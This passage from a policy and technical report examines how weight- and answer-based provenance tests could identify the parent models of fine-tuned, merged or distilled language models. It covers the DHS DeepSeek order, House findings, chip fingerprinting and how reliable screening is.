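| EU AI Act | The modifier normally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute | The teacher's training compute does not count towards the student's total |
| California SB 53 | Original and later training both count towards 10²⁶ operations | No separate rule for distillation in the definition of a frontier model |
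| New York RAISE Act, final version | Same definition as California | The separate rule for distillation has been removed |

None of these laws appears to require or mention technical provenance testing. Article 53 and the Commission's guidelines don't mention it, and the law firms' summaries of the California and New York laws describe no such requirement. Developers calculate and report their own compute, so a regulator that suspected an undeclared parent model would have to decide whether to run a test and how much weight to give the result.

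## Can tests enforce restrictions on models from a particular country?

The European, Californian and New York laws apply to a model regardless of its country of origin. Several American measures instead single out the Chinese company DeepSeek or, more broadly, AI from countries that the government considers adversaries. Applying such a rule to an app with DeepSeek's name on it does not require a provenance test. A test could help when an American company has downloaded a Chinese model, trained it further and renamed it, but only if the rule covers models derived from Chinese ones.

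### The order against DeepSeek

On 20 October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had. The department's secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had issued it on 24 July according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), or on 26 June according to Johnson (2026) in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. An agency can request an exception, for example if removal would stop it from carrying out a critical function.

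The order does not apply to national security systems. Private companies and individuals may also still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). But the department used a 2018 supply-chain security law under which contractors generally may not provide or use anything covered by an order to support a federal contract, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). A contractor that processes an agency's paperwork with a DeepSeek model could therefore be in breach even if the agency never sees the model.

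Agencies must remove DeepSeek's own products and also "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This probably includes a product that runs on DeepSeek weights fine-tuned by another company. It is less clear what else the phrase covers. A developer who trains a different model on text from DeepSeek has also used DeepSeek during development, and so has a programmer who asks DeepSeek to fix a bug. The order can hardly be meant to cover every program written with DeepSeek's help, but its wording sets no obvious limit.

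NVIDIA made AceReason-Nemotron-7B by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of a Qwen model from Alibaba, according to the documentation that Chang and colleagues cite. Although NVIDIA is American, a product that uses this model would seem to fall under the order, because DeepSeek fine-tuned the weights that NVIDIA started from.

A weight test could easily miss DeepSeek's part in this. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so NVIDIA's model should resemble both Alibaba's original and DeepSeek's version. A tester who compared it only with Alibaba's model would get a match and might stop there. To apply the order, the tester would have to show that NVIDIA started from DeepSeek's version rather than Alibaba's original. Shang and colleagues' method for identifying a particular fine-tuned parent is better suited to this than a test that identifies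 only the model family.

### Other American measures

A law passed in December 2025 already targeted the use of DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by Bot Mutiny. The Homeland Security order does not bind the Defense Department, which is not a civilian agency. A company that sells to both civilian and military customers therefore can't assume one definition of a DeepSeek product applies to all its contracts.

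U.S. Congress' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced in the Senate in June 2025, would cover more than DeepSeek. A federal council would list any AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary", and agencies could then exclude or remove listed AI. The bill had not become law by 19 October 2026, when its House sponsor, John Moolenaar, described what it would do "if passed" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

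The bill's main phrase does not mention modified models. If an American company fine-tunes Qwen, Alibaba developed most of what the model can do, but the American company produced the final version. A lawyer could argue that either company is the developer. The definitions summarised by LegisTrack include companies with significant foreign ownership or control, which addresses who owns the developer but not who trained the parent model. The bill therefore covers the original Qwen fairly clearly, but it is doubtful whether it covers the American version.

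Provenance tests could help the council decide whether to remove an entry from the bill's list. According to CongressDocket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI*, an owner could certify that its AI does not come from a foreign adversary, and the council would review the claim. If the council took "come from a foreign adversary" to include derived models, it could compare the owner's weights with those of Chinese models. A match would be a good reason to question the certificate. Finding no match would be weaker evidence in the owner's favor, because the true parent might not be among the models compared.

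The General Services Administration, which makes many purchases for other agencies, has also issued an AI clause for new contracts (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). An earlier draft would have required contractors to maximise their use of language models "developed, managed, and operated" by American companies (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). It allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source ones, if they did not create security or foreign-control risks. If a model was built from a foreign parent, the parent's weights would be hard to call incidental, because nearly every weight in the finished model started from them.

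### What the House committees found

On 20 November 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had begun investigating in April by sending letters to companies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

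Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash told the committees that its staff had tested, or at least downloaded, models from six or more Chinese companies. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system (Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)). Anysphere built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5.

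Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation, in the parts of the House report it reviewed, that any of the three companies had broken a law. The committees presented the companies as examples of a wider risk. In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the two chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

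The chairmen argue that models are harder to trace than equipment. An engineer can find a radio on a mast, but anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Payments don't reveal much either. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had neither paid nor signed a commercial agreement with any Chinese developer, so an investigator checking only invoices from Chinese companies would have found no sign of these models.

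The foreword also claims that each renamed product carries the original model's training and behaviour. That is too strong, because in experiments fine-tuning has preserved some traits and removed others.

One of the report's five groups of recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". Airbnb and DoorDash could tell the committees what they were running because their own engineers had chosen the models. A company that buys finished software may not know which models it uses. If the weights come with the software, the buyer's security team can compare them with a catalogue of known models. If the supplier keeps the weights on its own servers, the buyer has to ask the supplier or use one of the less certain tests based on a model's answers.

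### NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen

Tests could enforce a rule about Chinese ancestry only if traces of the parent model survived after another company had trained and renamed it. In August 2026, Chang and colleagues looked for such traces in NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA documents which of these started from Qwen weights, Llama weights or its own, so the researchers could check the resemblances they measured against the known parents.

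They used two methods. The first was the weight score from Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which they calculated for a catalogue of 184 models. The second, from the company VAIL, measures how a model behaves when it runs. The software feeds fixed tokens into the model and records its logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. It then builds a linear approximation of how the model turns inputs into scores, and summarises it with eigenvalues, numbers that describe how strongly the approximation stretches or shrinks its input in certain directions. VAIL's catalogue had 1,159 models.

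For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in the catalogue, the closest 15 for Cisco's method and the closest 100 for VAIL's. They then counted how many of these neighbours were Qwen models. A simple count isn't enough, since Qwen models would appear among the neighbours by chance if the catalogue contained many of them. The researchers therefore calculated

enrichment = (Qwen's share of the neighbours) / (Qwen's share of the catalogue)

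Qwen models made up 14.9% of VAIL's catalogue, so 100 neighbours picked at random would include about 15 of them. The 27 Nemotron models with documented Qwen parents had an average of 28.1 Qwen models among their 100 neighbours, an enrichment of 1.89 (28.1 / 14.9). In Cisco's catalogue, Qwen's share was 12.0%, so 15 random neighbours would include an average of 1.8 Qwen models. The 22 Nemotron models with Qwen parents had an average of 3.1, an enrichment of 1.74.

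| Parent of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Enrichment, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL | Enrichment, VAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 1.74 | 28.1% | 1.89 |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 0.99 | 20.4% | 1.37 |
| Llama | 0.0% | 0.00 | 3.9% | 0.26 |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the models' neighbour shares among the groups 100,000 times for each method. None of the shuffles of Cisco's results produced an ordering as strong as the actual one, and only one shuffle of VAIL's did. The evidence is somewhat weaker than these counts suggest, because the models are less independent than the calculation assumes. For example, VAIL's catalogue includes OpenReasoning-Nemotron in four sizes.

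Other companies' models did not show the same pattern. Google's models had about as many Qwen neighbours as chance would produce in VAIL's catalogue (an enrichment of 1.00) and slightly fewer in Cisco's (0.81). Meta's models had far fewer than chance would produce in both catalogues. The researchers chose these models for comparison because none had a documented Qwen parent, but they did not verify that the models were independent of Qwen.

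The two methods gave different results for the models that NVIDIA had trained from its own weights. Cisco's method found that these resembled Qwen no more than chance would predict, while VAIL's found more Qwen neighbours than expected. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, so its own models might have learned to behave like Qwen without inheriting any weights, which would fit both results. But Cisco's catalogue had only nine such models and VAIL's had ten, and the difference could also come from which models each catalogue included or how each method works.

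Although the averages differ, the results for individual models overlap a great deal. In Cisco's catalogue, Qwen's share of the neighbours ranged from 7% to 33% both for models with Qwen parents and for models trained from NVIDIA's own weights. In VAIL's, at least one model with a Qwen parent had no Qwen models among its closest 100. A regulator could not set a threshold for Qwen's share that reliably separated Qwen's descendants from other models. It would do better to compare each model directly with the Qwen model it might have come from.

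The way the study counts neighbours may partly explain the overlap. A Nemotron model with a Qwen parent is likely to resemble other such Nemotron models, but the study counts those as NVIDIA's. Cisco's catalogue had 22 of these models, so each had 21 others that could fill its 15 neighbour places, while there were only about 22 Qwen models. The enrichment figures may therefore understate how much of Qwen remains in these models.

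Shared data, teacher models or designs can also make models alike, so Chang and colleagues do not treat the resemblance as proof that any particular model came from Qwen. They identified the parent models from NVIDIA's documentation rather than from the tests. They did not examine where the training data came from, whether Alibaba has access to the finished models, or whether the models are secure.

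Two of the four researchers work for Cisco and two for VAIL. Each company supplied its own tool and stands to gain if governments and buyers decide that they need provenance tests. The case was also easier than the ones a regulator would face, because NVIDIA had been open about the parent models, while a company trying to avoid a ban would have a reason to hide them.

### Which evidence fits which risk?

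A government may restrict Chinese models because it fears that data will leak, that the models contain hidden flaws, or that companies will depend on a supplier they can't trust. It may also want to deny business to a particular company. Chang and colleagues argue that each of these reasons requires different evidence.

| Risk or aim | Evidence needed | What a provenance test can contribute |
|---|---|---|
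| Remote access to data or systems | Where the model runs, what its software sends over the network, who can update it | Almost nothing |
| Flaws or behaviour inherited from the parent | The model's ancestry, then security and behavioural tests of the model itself | A reason to examine the model |
| Dependence on a foreign supplier | Which models and licences a company relies on, and how long it would take to replace them | Evidence of undisclosed parents |
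| Sanctions or purchasing preferences | Who developed and sold the product, who owns them, and who gets paid | Evidence that a named company's weights are in the product |

Most of Mullin's reasons for the DeepSeek order concern remote access. People who use DeepSeek's own service send their questions to servers in China, where the authorities have broad powers to obtain data from companies. Johnson notes that some of the other privacy and data-collection concerns could apply to American models too. A copy of DeepSeek on an agency's own server can run without connecting to China, and so can Airbnb's version of Qwen. According to Prokerala, the House committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

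Mullin also warned that the models might contain malware or other security flaws. This is a better reason to restrict modified copies, because a flaw in the parent's weights could survive fine-tuning. The House report adds that ordinary evaluations may fail to detect differences in how Chinese models behave. If so, a model that passes a security team's tests may still be unsafe, and a cautious agency might reasonably reject any model descended from one it distrusts. A provenance test would then be useful, even though it doesn't check for flaws.

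A company that has downloaded a model under an irrevocable licence can keep running that copy whatever the developer does later. But it may come to depend on new versions, and the developer could change their terms or stop publishing them. The House committees mention that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. DoorDash's estimate that replacing one model would take six months is more useful evidence of dependence than any measure of how closely that model resembles its parent.

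Whether a model's ancestry matters under sanctions depends on their wording. If a rule forbids payments to a Chinese developer, a company that downloads the developer's weights for free may not have broken it. If the rule forbids using the developer's technology, the origin of the weights matters, and a test could help to identify it.

None of these restrictions would stop an attacker from using a Chinese model. A ban on government purchases does not prevent an attacker from downloading open weights. The House report describes breaches at several South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

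### The case against rules based on origin

The most obvious objection is cost. When the committees asked DoorDash about its models in August, Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically motivated and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the dispute, but the committees partly agree about the cost. They found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on both price and performance, so a ban would leave some companies with a more expensive or less capable product.

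A second objection is that the publisher's country is a poor substitute for the facts that matter. A rule based on it would restrict a Chinese model that runs on an isolated American server, but allow an American model made from the same weights. Extending the rule to derived models would remove that inconsistency, but it would also restrict much of NVIDIA's Nemotron family and many other models whose developers have no connection with China except that they downloaded a Chinese model.

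Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, makes nationality even harder to define. In September 2026, three American agencies said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from leading American models since late 2024 (Bot Mutiny). Some Chinese models would be partly American if training on a model's outputs passed on its nationality. If nationality depends only on the weights, an American company could train a new model almost entirely on DeepSeek's answers and call it purely American.

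The best argument for an origin rule is that it is easy to apply. An official can look up a company's headquarters in a few minutes, while a thorough security evaluation takes specialists much longer and may still miss a backdoor. For a system that controls weapons or holds secrets, it may be sensible to exclude every model from a distrusted developer without showing that any particular model is dangerous. The argument is weaker for low-stakes uses, such as an assistant that answers questions about holiday bookings.

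But a rule that covers derived models is less simple. A test can only compare a suspect model with particular other models, and someone else has to decide which of those count as Chinese. A workable rule would list the restricted parent models and specify whether it covers distillation, merges and models several generations removed. It would also have to specify how to treat AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which an American company made by modifying a Chinese company's version of another Chinese company's model. With those choices made, a weight test could at least provide evidence of whether a model falls under the rule.

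### Using weights to identify chips

The United States also restricts which chips companies can export to China, and a model's weights can contain evidence of those chips. In November 2026, Will DePue examined the weights of published Chinese models for signs of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which companies can't export to China without a licence. Unemployment Labs published the results in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

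The method relies on the random numbers used as a model's starting weights. A chip generates these from a seed, and because its processor cores share the work, the arrangement of the numbers can depend on how many cores it has. Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of their starting values. DePue tried different seeds and chip layouts until one combination reproduced the traces. Two types of Blackwell chip have 148 cores and two others have 152, so the method can distinguish one pair from the other, but not chips with the same layout.

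Even a faint trace can be strong evidence, because a model has so many weights. If n weights have a correlation of r with a candidate set of starting values, that correlation is about r√n standard deviations above the level expected by chance. A correlation of 0.001 across 10 billion weights would be 100 standard deviations above that level.

DePue had to allow for having tried about 6 trillion possibilities. The best of N chance matches should reach roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations, which is 7.7 here and close to DePue's own estimate of 8. For six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, the strongest matches with Blackwell chips were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

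The six models include DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, NVIDIA's previous generation of chips, as did the newest Alibaba and Zhipu models that DePue could read. DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the results matched the disclosures every time. DePue also reproduced the patterns for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 on Blackwell chips.

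The analysis shows which kind of chip probably generated the starting weights. A company could in principle generate these on one chip and train the model on others, so the match is evidence, but not proof, that the model was trained on Blackwell chips. Specially configured AMD chips could produce the same pattern, but DePue ruled them out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers them very unlikely for the other five models. The United States also restricts the export of these AMD chips to China.

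DePue also estimated that each training run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, assuming the same type of chip did both jobs. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for the older DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek has said it used 2,048.

A finding that a company used Blackwell chips does not prove that anyone broke the export rules. The weights do not show where the chips were or how the company got access to them, and the company might have rented them in another country. To prove a violation, investigators would need evidence such as shipping records, rental contracts or the location of the data centre.

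The same traces can also give clues to a model's ancestry. Kimi K3.1-Pro started from the same seed as Kimi K3, and DePue suggests it may be a further-trained version of that model. Under Cisco's Constitution, though, a shared seed alone does not establish that one model was derived from another. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code's weights are older and match Hopper chips, but a small part matches Blackwell, which suggests that Moonshot added new weights to an existing model.

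## How far can a test be trusted once a model has been freely modified?

Anyone who applies a licence or an origin rule to a renamed model has to test it as its latest developer left it. By then the weights may have been changed several times, and each change can weaken the traces of the parent model. The most useful evidence on how much of these traces survives comes from studies that run several tests on the same models, because researchers usually report the accuracy of their own test on models they chose themselves.

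### Comparing tests on the same models

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built a benchmark called LeaFBench from seven base models and their descendants. Of its 149 entries, 65 are separate models, including fine-tuned, quantised and merged ones. The other 84 are the seven instruction-tuned models again, run with different hidden instructions, settings or added documents. The team compared 13 source models with every entry, making 1,937 pairs, and measured how many related pairs each test found when it wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones.

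| Test | What it compares | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues' test | Spread of the weights in each layer | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Combinations of weights | 94.3% |
| REEF | Numbers inside the models as they read a text | 63.4% |
| Gradient | How the models' errors respond to small changes in the weights | 37.4% |
| MET | Answers | 35.6% |
| SEF | Answers | 28.2% |
| LLMmap | Answers | 25.3% |
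| TRAP | Answers | 22.7% |

Tests that read the weights did far better than the rest, though the benchmark inflates their scores. The 84 extra entries have the same weights as the instruction-tuned models, so a weight test that recognises one of those models automatically gets 12 more entries right.

The statistic that Yoon and colleagues used to accuse Huawei performed best on LeaFBench. It even distinguished Qwen2.5-7B from Qwen2.5-14B, two models that Alibaba trained separately. This makes the statistic more credible than its critics suggested, but LeaFBench contains no mixture-of-experts models like Pangu Pro MoE, so it did not test the kind of conversion they alleged.

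The answer-only tests did badly partly because some of them have a different purpose. MET, for example, checks whether a service is running exactly the model it advertises, not whether it is running a descendant of that model. Zhang and colleagues also got poor results from four older answer-only tests, which found 7% to 19% of related pairs, compared with 87.8% for their own test, Stemma, at the same false-positive rate. The older tests found 14% to 47% when the source was an instruction-tuned model, so that both models received chat formatting, but 2% or less when it was a plain base model. Newer methods are improving on these results. *SetPrint* (2026), which compares how two models' answers change when the tester alters the questions, outperformed the other training-free, answer-only methods it was compared with on LeaFBench.

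*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six tests on 56 models from seven families, with 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. A similarity of 0.5 or more counted as a match. HuRef found 93.9% of the related pairs, and a plain cosine similarity between the weights found 91.7% of those it could process. Neither made a false match. REEF and two similar tests, CREF and AttnDiff, found every related pair, but REEF also wrongly matched 100% of the unrelated pairs, CREF 98% and AttnDiff 71%.

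REEF uses a measure called centred kernel alignment, which checks whether two models treat the same texts as similar to each other. Tang and colleagues showed that with 200 texts and 8,192 numbers per text, it gives two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976. A known correction reduces this to 0.001. But even with the correction, seven unrelated models had an average similarity of 0.69, probably because they had learned from similar text. The same seven designs with random weights averaged 0.46. As with the LayerNorm weights in South Korea, the scores were hard to interpret without a baseline from unrelated models. A higher threshold would have removed many of REEF's false matches but also missed real ones, as in LeaFBench.

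The sixth test, TrFP, is Tang and colleagues' own. It measures how strongly each layer changes the numbers that pass through it:

ρ = |h_out − h_in| / |h_in|

Here h_in is the list of numbers entering the layer, h_out is the list leaving it, and the bars mean the length of a list. If a layer turns (3, 4) into (3, 5), then ρ = 1/5 = 0.2. The test records ρ for 200 texts at every layer, along with the difference in ρ between neighbouring layers and the total distance the numbers have moved since the first layer. The test found every related pair and made no false matches, but no independent team has yet reported a comparison that includes it.

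Most published accuracy figures, including those of Nikolić and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, are based on the assumption that the developer who modified the model was not trying to hide its parent. A developer who is trying to hide it and knows how a test works may be able to lower the test's success rate.

### Quantisation and light fine-tuning

Shao and colleagues also reported an AUC for each kind of modification. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

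| Modification | Models | HuRef | Yoon and colleagues' test | REEF | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.851 | 0.743 |
| Fine-tuning with a small add-on, such as LoRA | 9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.661 |
| Other fine-tuning | 18 | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.843 | 0.619 |
| Merging | 9 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.670 |
| Distillation | 7 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.843 | 0.567 |

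Quantisation leaves the overall pattern of the weights intact, so both weight tests ranked every related pair above every unrelated one. TRAP had the highest AUC of the four answer-only tests for each modification in the table, but it was far less reliable than the weight tests.

The main difficulty with quantised models is practical. Tang and colleagues could not calculate the plain cosine for them because the compressed files store weights in a different form. Bin Adil and Aamir did calculate one for a quantised Mistral-7B, so rounding does not itself prevent the calculation. Tang and colleagues' version of HuRef gave scores above 0.97 for two quantised models but only 0.007 for a quantised OLMo 2. Rounding can hardly change a model that much, so the way the test handled the file is a more likely cause. An examiner who gets a result like this should check the software before clearing the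 model.

Light fine-tuning also has little effect on weight tests. Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with a finance model made by training it on another 5 million tokens, and found a cosine similarity of 0.998. The similarity was above 0.999 for a model trained on 1.8 billion tokens of mathematics instead.

### Long further training

Much longer training has a visible effect. These are some of Tang and colleagues' scores for models that descend from Llama 2 7B, with the average for unrelated pairs in their 56-model comparison:

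| Model | Change from Llama 2 7B | Weight cosine | HuRef | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million more tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion more tokens | 0.93 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion more tokens | 0.53 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Llemma | 700 billion more tokens | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B, first version | Pruning | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
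| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B, final version | Pruning, then more training | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Average unrelated pair | None | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The cosine between Llemma and Llama 2 is 0.51, just above the 0.5 threshold for identifying Llemma as a descendant. But 0.51 is still very strong evidence, since unrelated models average 0.03. A tester who had measured that baseline could safely use a lower threshold. Zhu and colleagues' test, which has a baseline built in, easily linked the same two models.

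HuRef almost completely failed to detect the origins of Code Llama and Llemma. Its score in this test depends partly on the embeddings of 4,096 rare tokens, which may change a lot when a developer trains on new kinds of text or alters the vocabulary. Cisco's tool had similar trouble with a rebuilt vocabulary.

### Merging and pruning

Weight tests can still identify a merged model's family, but merging makes its parents harder to identify. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test based on how models internally represent requests they refuse. In one experiment, the test matched all 76 derived models to the correct base family out of six. The correct family's lead over the second-best match was largest for quantised models and smallest for merged models.

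Tang and colleagues compared EvoLLM-JP, a Japanese model made by merging three others, with each of those three, and nearly every test gave all three high scores. But all three descend from Mistral 7B, so a fourth descendant that wasn't in the merge might have scored highly too. To show that a particular model went into a merge, a tester has to compare its score with the scores of close relatives that did not.

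A plain cosine test can fail completely on a pruned model. In the table, the pruned models' cosine with Llama 2 is no higher than that of unrelated models. Many of the parent's weights survive, but removing some hidden units shifts the positions of the rest, so the test compares each weight with the wrong counterpart. Methods that first match up the units or layers can recover the connection, as Zhu and colleagues did for the pruned Llama 3.2 3B. HuRef's score of 0.41 also suggests a connection, because unrelated pairs average almost zero, although it falls below the 0.5 threshold.

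TrFP scores stayed at about 0.9 for these models, but one result looks wrong. After the 2.7-billion-parameter pruned model was fine-tuned on conversations, its reported TrFP similarity to the unpruned Llama 2 rose from 0.91 to 0.9996, and its REEF score rose from 0.67 to 0.999. A little fine-tuning should not restore what pruning removed, so the team may have loaded the wrong model for those tests.

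### Distillation into new weights

Distillation is the hardest case because a student model can pick up its teacher's behaviour without inheriting any of its weights. If the student started from random weights, an accurate weight test will find no match with the teacher. An answer test may find a resemblance, but the two models could also be alike because they learned from the same public text.

LeaFBench does not contradict this, although both weight tests had an AUC of 1.000 for distilled models. Shao and colleagues counted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as a descendant of Qwen, which supplied its weights, so a test got credit for finding Qwen. The benchmark did not measure whether any test could identify R1, the teacher.

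Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, did try to identify teachers. They found this very difficult with the student alone, but much easier with an earlier version of the student for comparison. For a text y by a possible teacher, the score is

f(y) = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)

where ℓ_S is the student's average loss per token (how badly it predicts the text) and ℓ_R is the earlier version's. Suppose the student's loss is 0.80 on teacher A's texts and 0.75 on teacher B's. B looks like the better match. But if the earlier version's losses were 1.20 and 0.90, the student has improved by 0.40 on A's texts and only 0.15 on B's, which points to A. B's writing was simply easier to predict from the start.

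Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 students from three teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. When the tester knew that one of four candidates was the teacher, the method picked the right one for every student. Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher is harder, so they required the best candidate to beat the second-best by a set margin on two collections of questions. This test detected the teacher for 13 of the 19 students. It succeeded for all 12 students of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B, which write out their reasoning, but for only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which does not.

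The researchers then removed the true teacher from the candidates, so that any match would be false. The test produced no false matches when they had set the margin using other students of the same teacher. When they had set it without that teacher's students, 5 of the 19 students produced a false match. The second result is probably more realistic, because a real investigator will often encounter a teacher that was not used to calibrate the test.

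On seven public models trained on R1's output, the method identified R1 every time from a list of ten candidates, and the stricter test detected six of the seven. But when the tester had R1's final answers without its written reasoning, the method never identified R1. This is a serious limitation for closed models, whose developers often hide the reasoning or publish only a summary. The method also needs token probabilities from the suspect and a suitable earlier version.

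Rawat and colleagues also applied it to models with disputed histories. Alibaba's QwQ-32B showed a strong shift towards R1 compared with a preview version from two months before R1's release. That would fit Alibaba having trained on R1's output, but the researchers call these results preliminary, partly because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. One of the six researchers works for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in detecting distillation.

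Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, first trained their own distilled and independent models, then used them to judge a suspect's score. Their test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, but they tried only one teacher and one type of student. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) looks for a teacher's influence on how a mixture-of-experts student routes inputs among its experts, and reports accuracy of up to 100% in its own experiments.

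A developer can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to everything its model writes. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test for student models trained on such text and evaluates it on 24 student designs, with 50 distilled models each. Even when the teacher model's output was less random than usual, which badly weakened an older test, the new test flagged every student under one watermark setting and about half under another. The test cannot help a developer whose earlier output had no watermark.

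### From a benchmark to a screening programme

Suppose a repository screens 10,000 models for descendants of certain listed parents, and 100 of the models are descendants. The test finds 85% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900. The repository gets 85 true matches and 99 false alarms, so more than half of the models it flags are not descendants.

The general formula for the share of flagged models that are truly derived is

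πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of all models that are derived, s is the share of those that the test finds, and f is the share of the others that it wrongly flags. In this example, π is 0.01 and the result is 46%. If half of the models were descendants, as in Cisco's collection of 111 pairs, the same test would give 4,250 true matches and only 50 false alarms, and 99% of its matches would be right. The test has not become any better. There are just fewer innocent models for it to flag by mistake.

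The 1% false-match rate has to apply to the whole list of possible parents. If the test wrongly flags 1% of individual comparisons and the list has 20 parents, a model built from none of them has an 18% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99²⁰), assuming the errors are independent. That would produce about 1,800 false alarms per 10,000 such models.

Published false-positive rates are also less certain than they look. TrFP made no false matches on 672 unrelated pairs. If all those pairs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.45%, or 44 false alarms in the example. But the pairs come from only seven families, which make 21 combinations, and models from the same family tend to give the same result. If the study amounts to 21 independent comparisons, the true rate could be as high as 13%. LeaFBench has the same weakness because its roughly 1,660 unrelated pairs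 also come from seven families.

### Adding a second test

The repository can run a second test on the 184 flagged models. If this test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will confirm about 72 of the 85 true matches and only one of the 99 false alarms. Nearly all the confirmed matches will be correct, but the number of missed descendants will rise from 15 to 28.

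| Tests used | True matches | False alarms | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 85 | 99 | 46% |
| Two, with independent errors | 72 | 1 | 99% |
| Two, when the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 72 | 50 | 59% |

Adding a second test helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as similar tests often do. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, REEF wrongly matched all 672 pairs of unrelated models. CREF would have corrected only 14 of those errors and AttnDiff about 192, because all three tests measure similarities that unrelated models can acquire from similar training.

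Weight tests can also fail on the same model. In LeaFBench, HuRef and the statistic from Yoon and colleagues both ranked the related pairs perfectly for every source model except TinyLlama, 12 of the 13. Using one to check the other would therefore have helped less than their overall accuracy suggests.

A second test is more useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence. If an answer test wrongly links two separately trained models, such as the Pythias, another answer test might repeat the mistake, but a test that matches hidden units should not. The repository can also check release dates, training logs and files. These can be wrong too, but they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason as a similarity score.

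### What a negative result leaves open

In the example, 9,816 models pass the first test, and 15 of them descend from a listed parent. A pass is useful because it lowers the chance of such descent from 1% to about 0.15%. But it gives no evidence about descent from unlisted parents, and even Cisco's catalogue covers only a tiny part of the models on Hugging Face.

When Rawat and colleagues removed R1 from the list of candidate teachers, the test correctly matched none of R1's seven students to any other teacher. A reader who took those results to mean that the models had no teacher would have been wrong about all seven.

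Some tests name a model family even when the correct one is not among the candidates. The refusal-based test with 100% accuracy always picked the most similar of six families, and every model in the experiment belonged to one of them. It would also have assigned a family to a model built from scratch. To avoid this, the test needs a minimum similarity score for a match, but the 100% figure does not measure how many real descendants would reach that score.

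The parent model may also be private, such as an internal model that a company never released or weights it received under a confidential agreement. No public catalogue will contain it, but an examiner might still find a match if a related model has been published.

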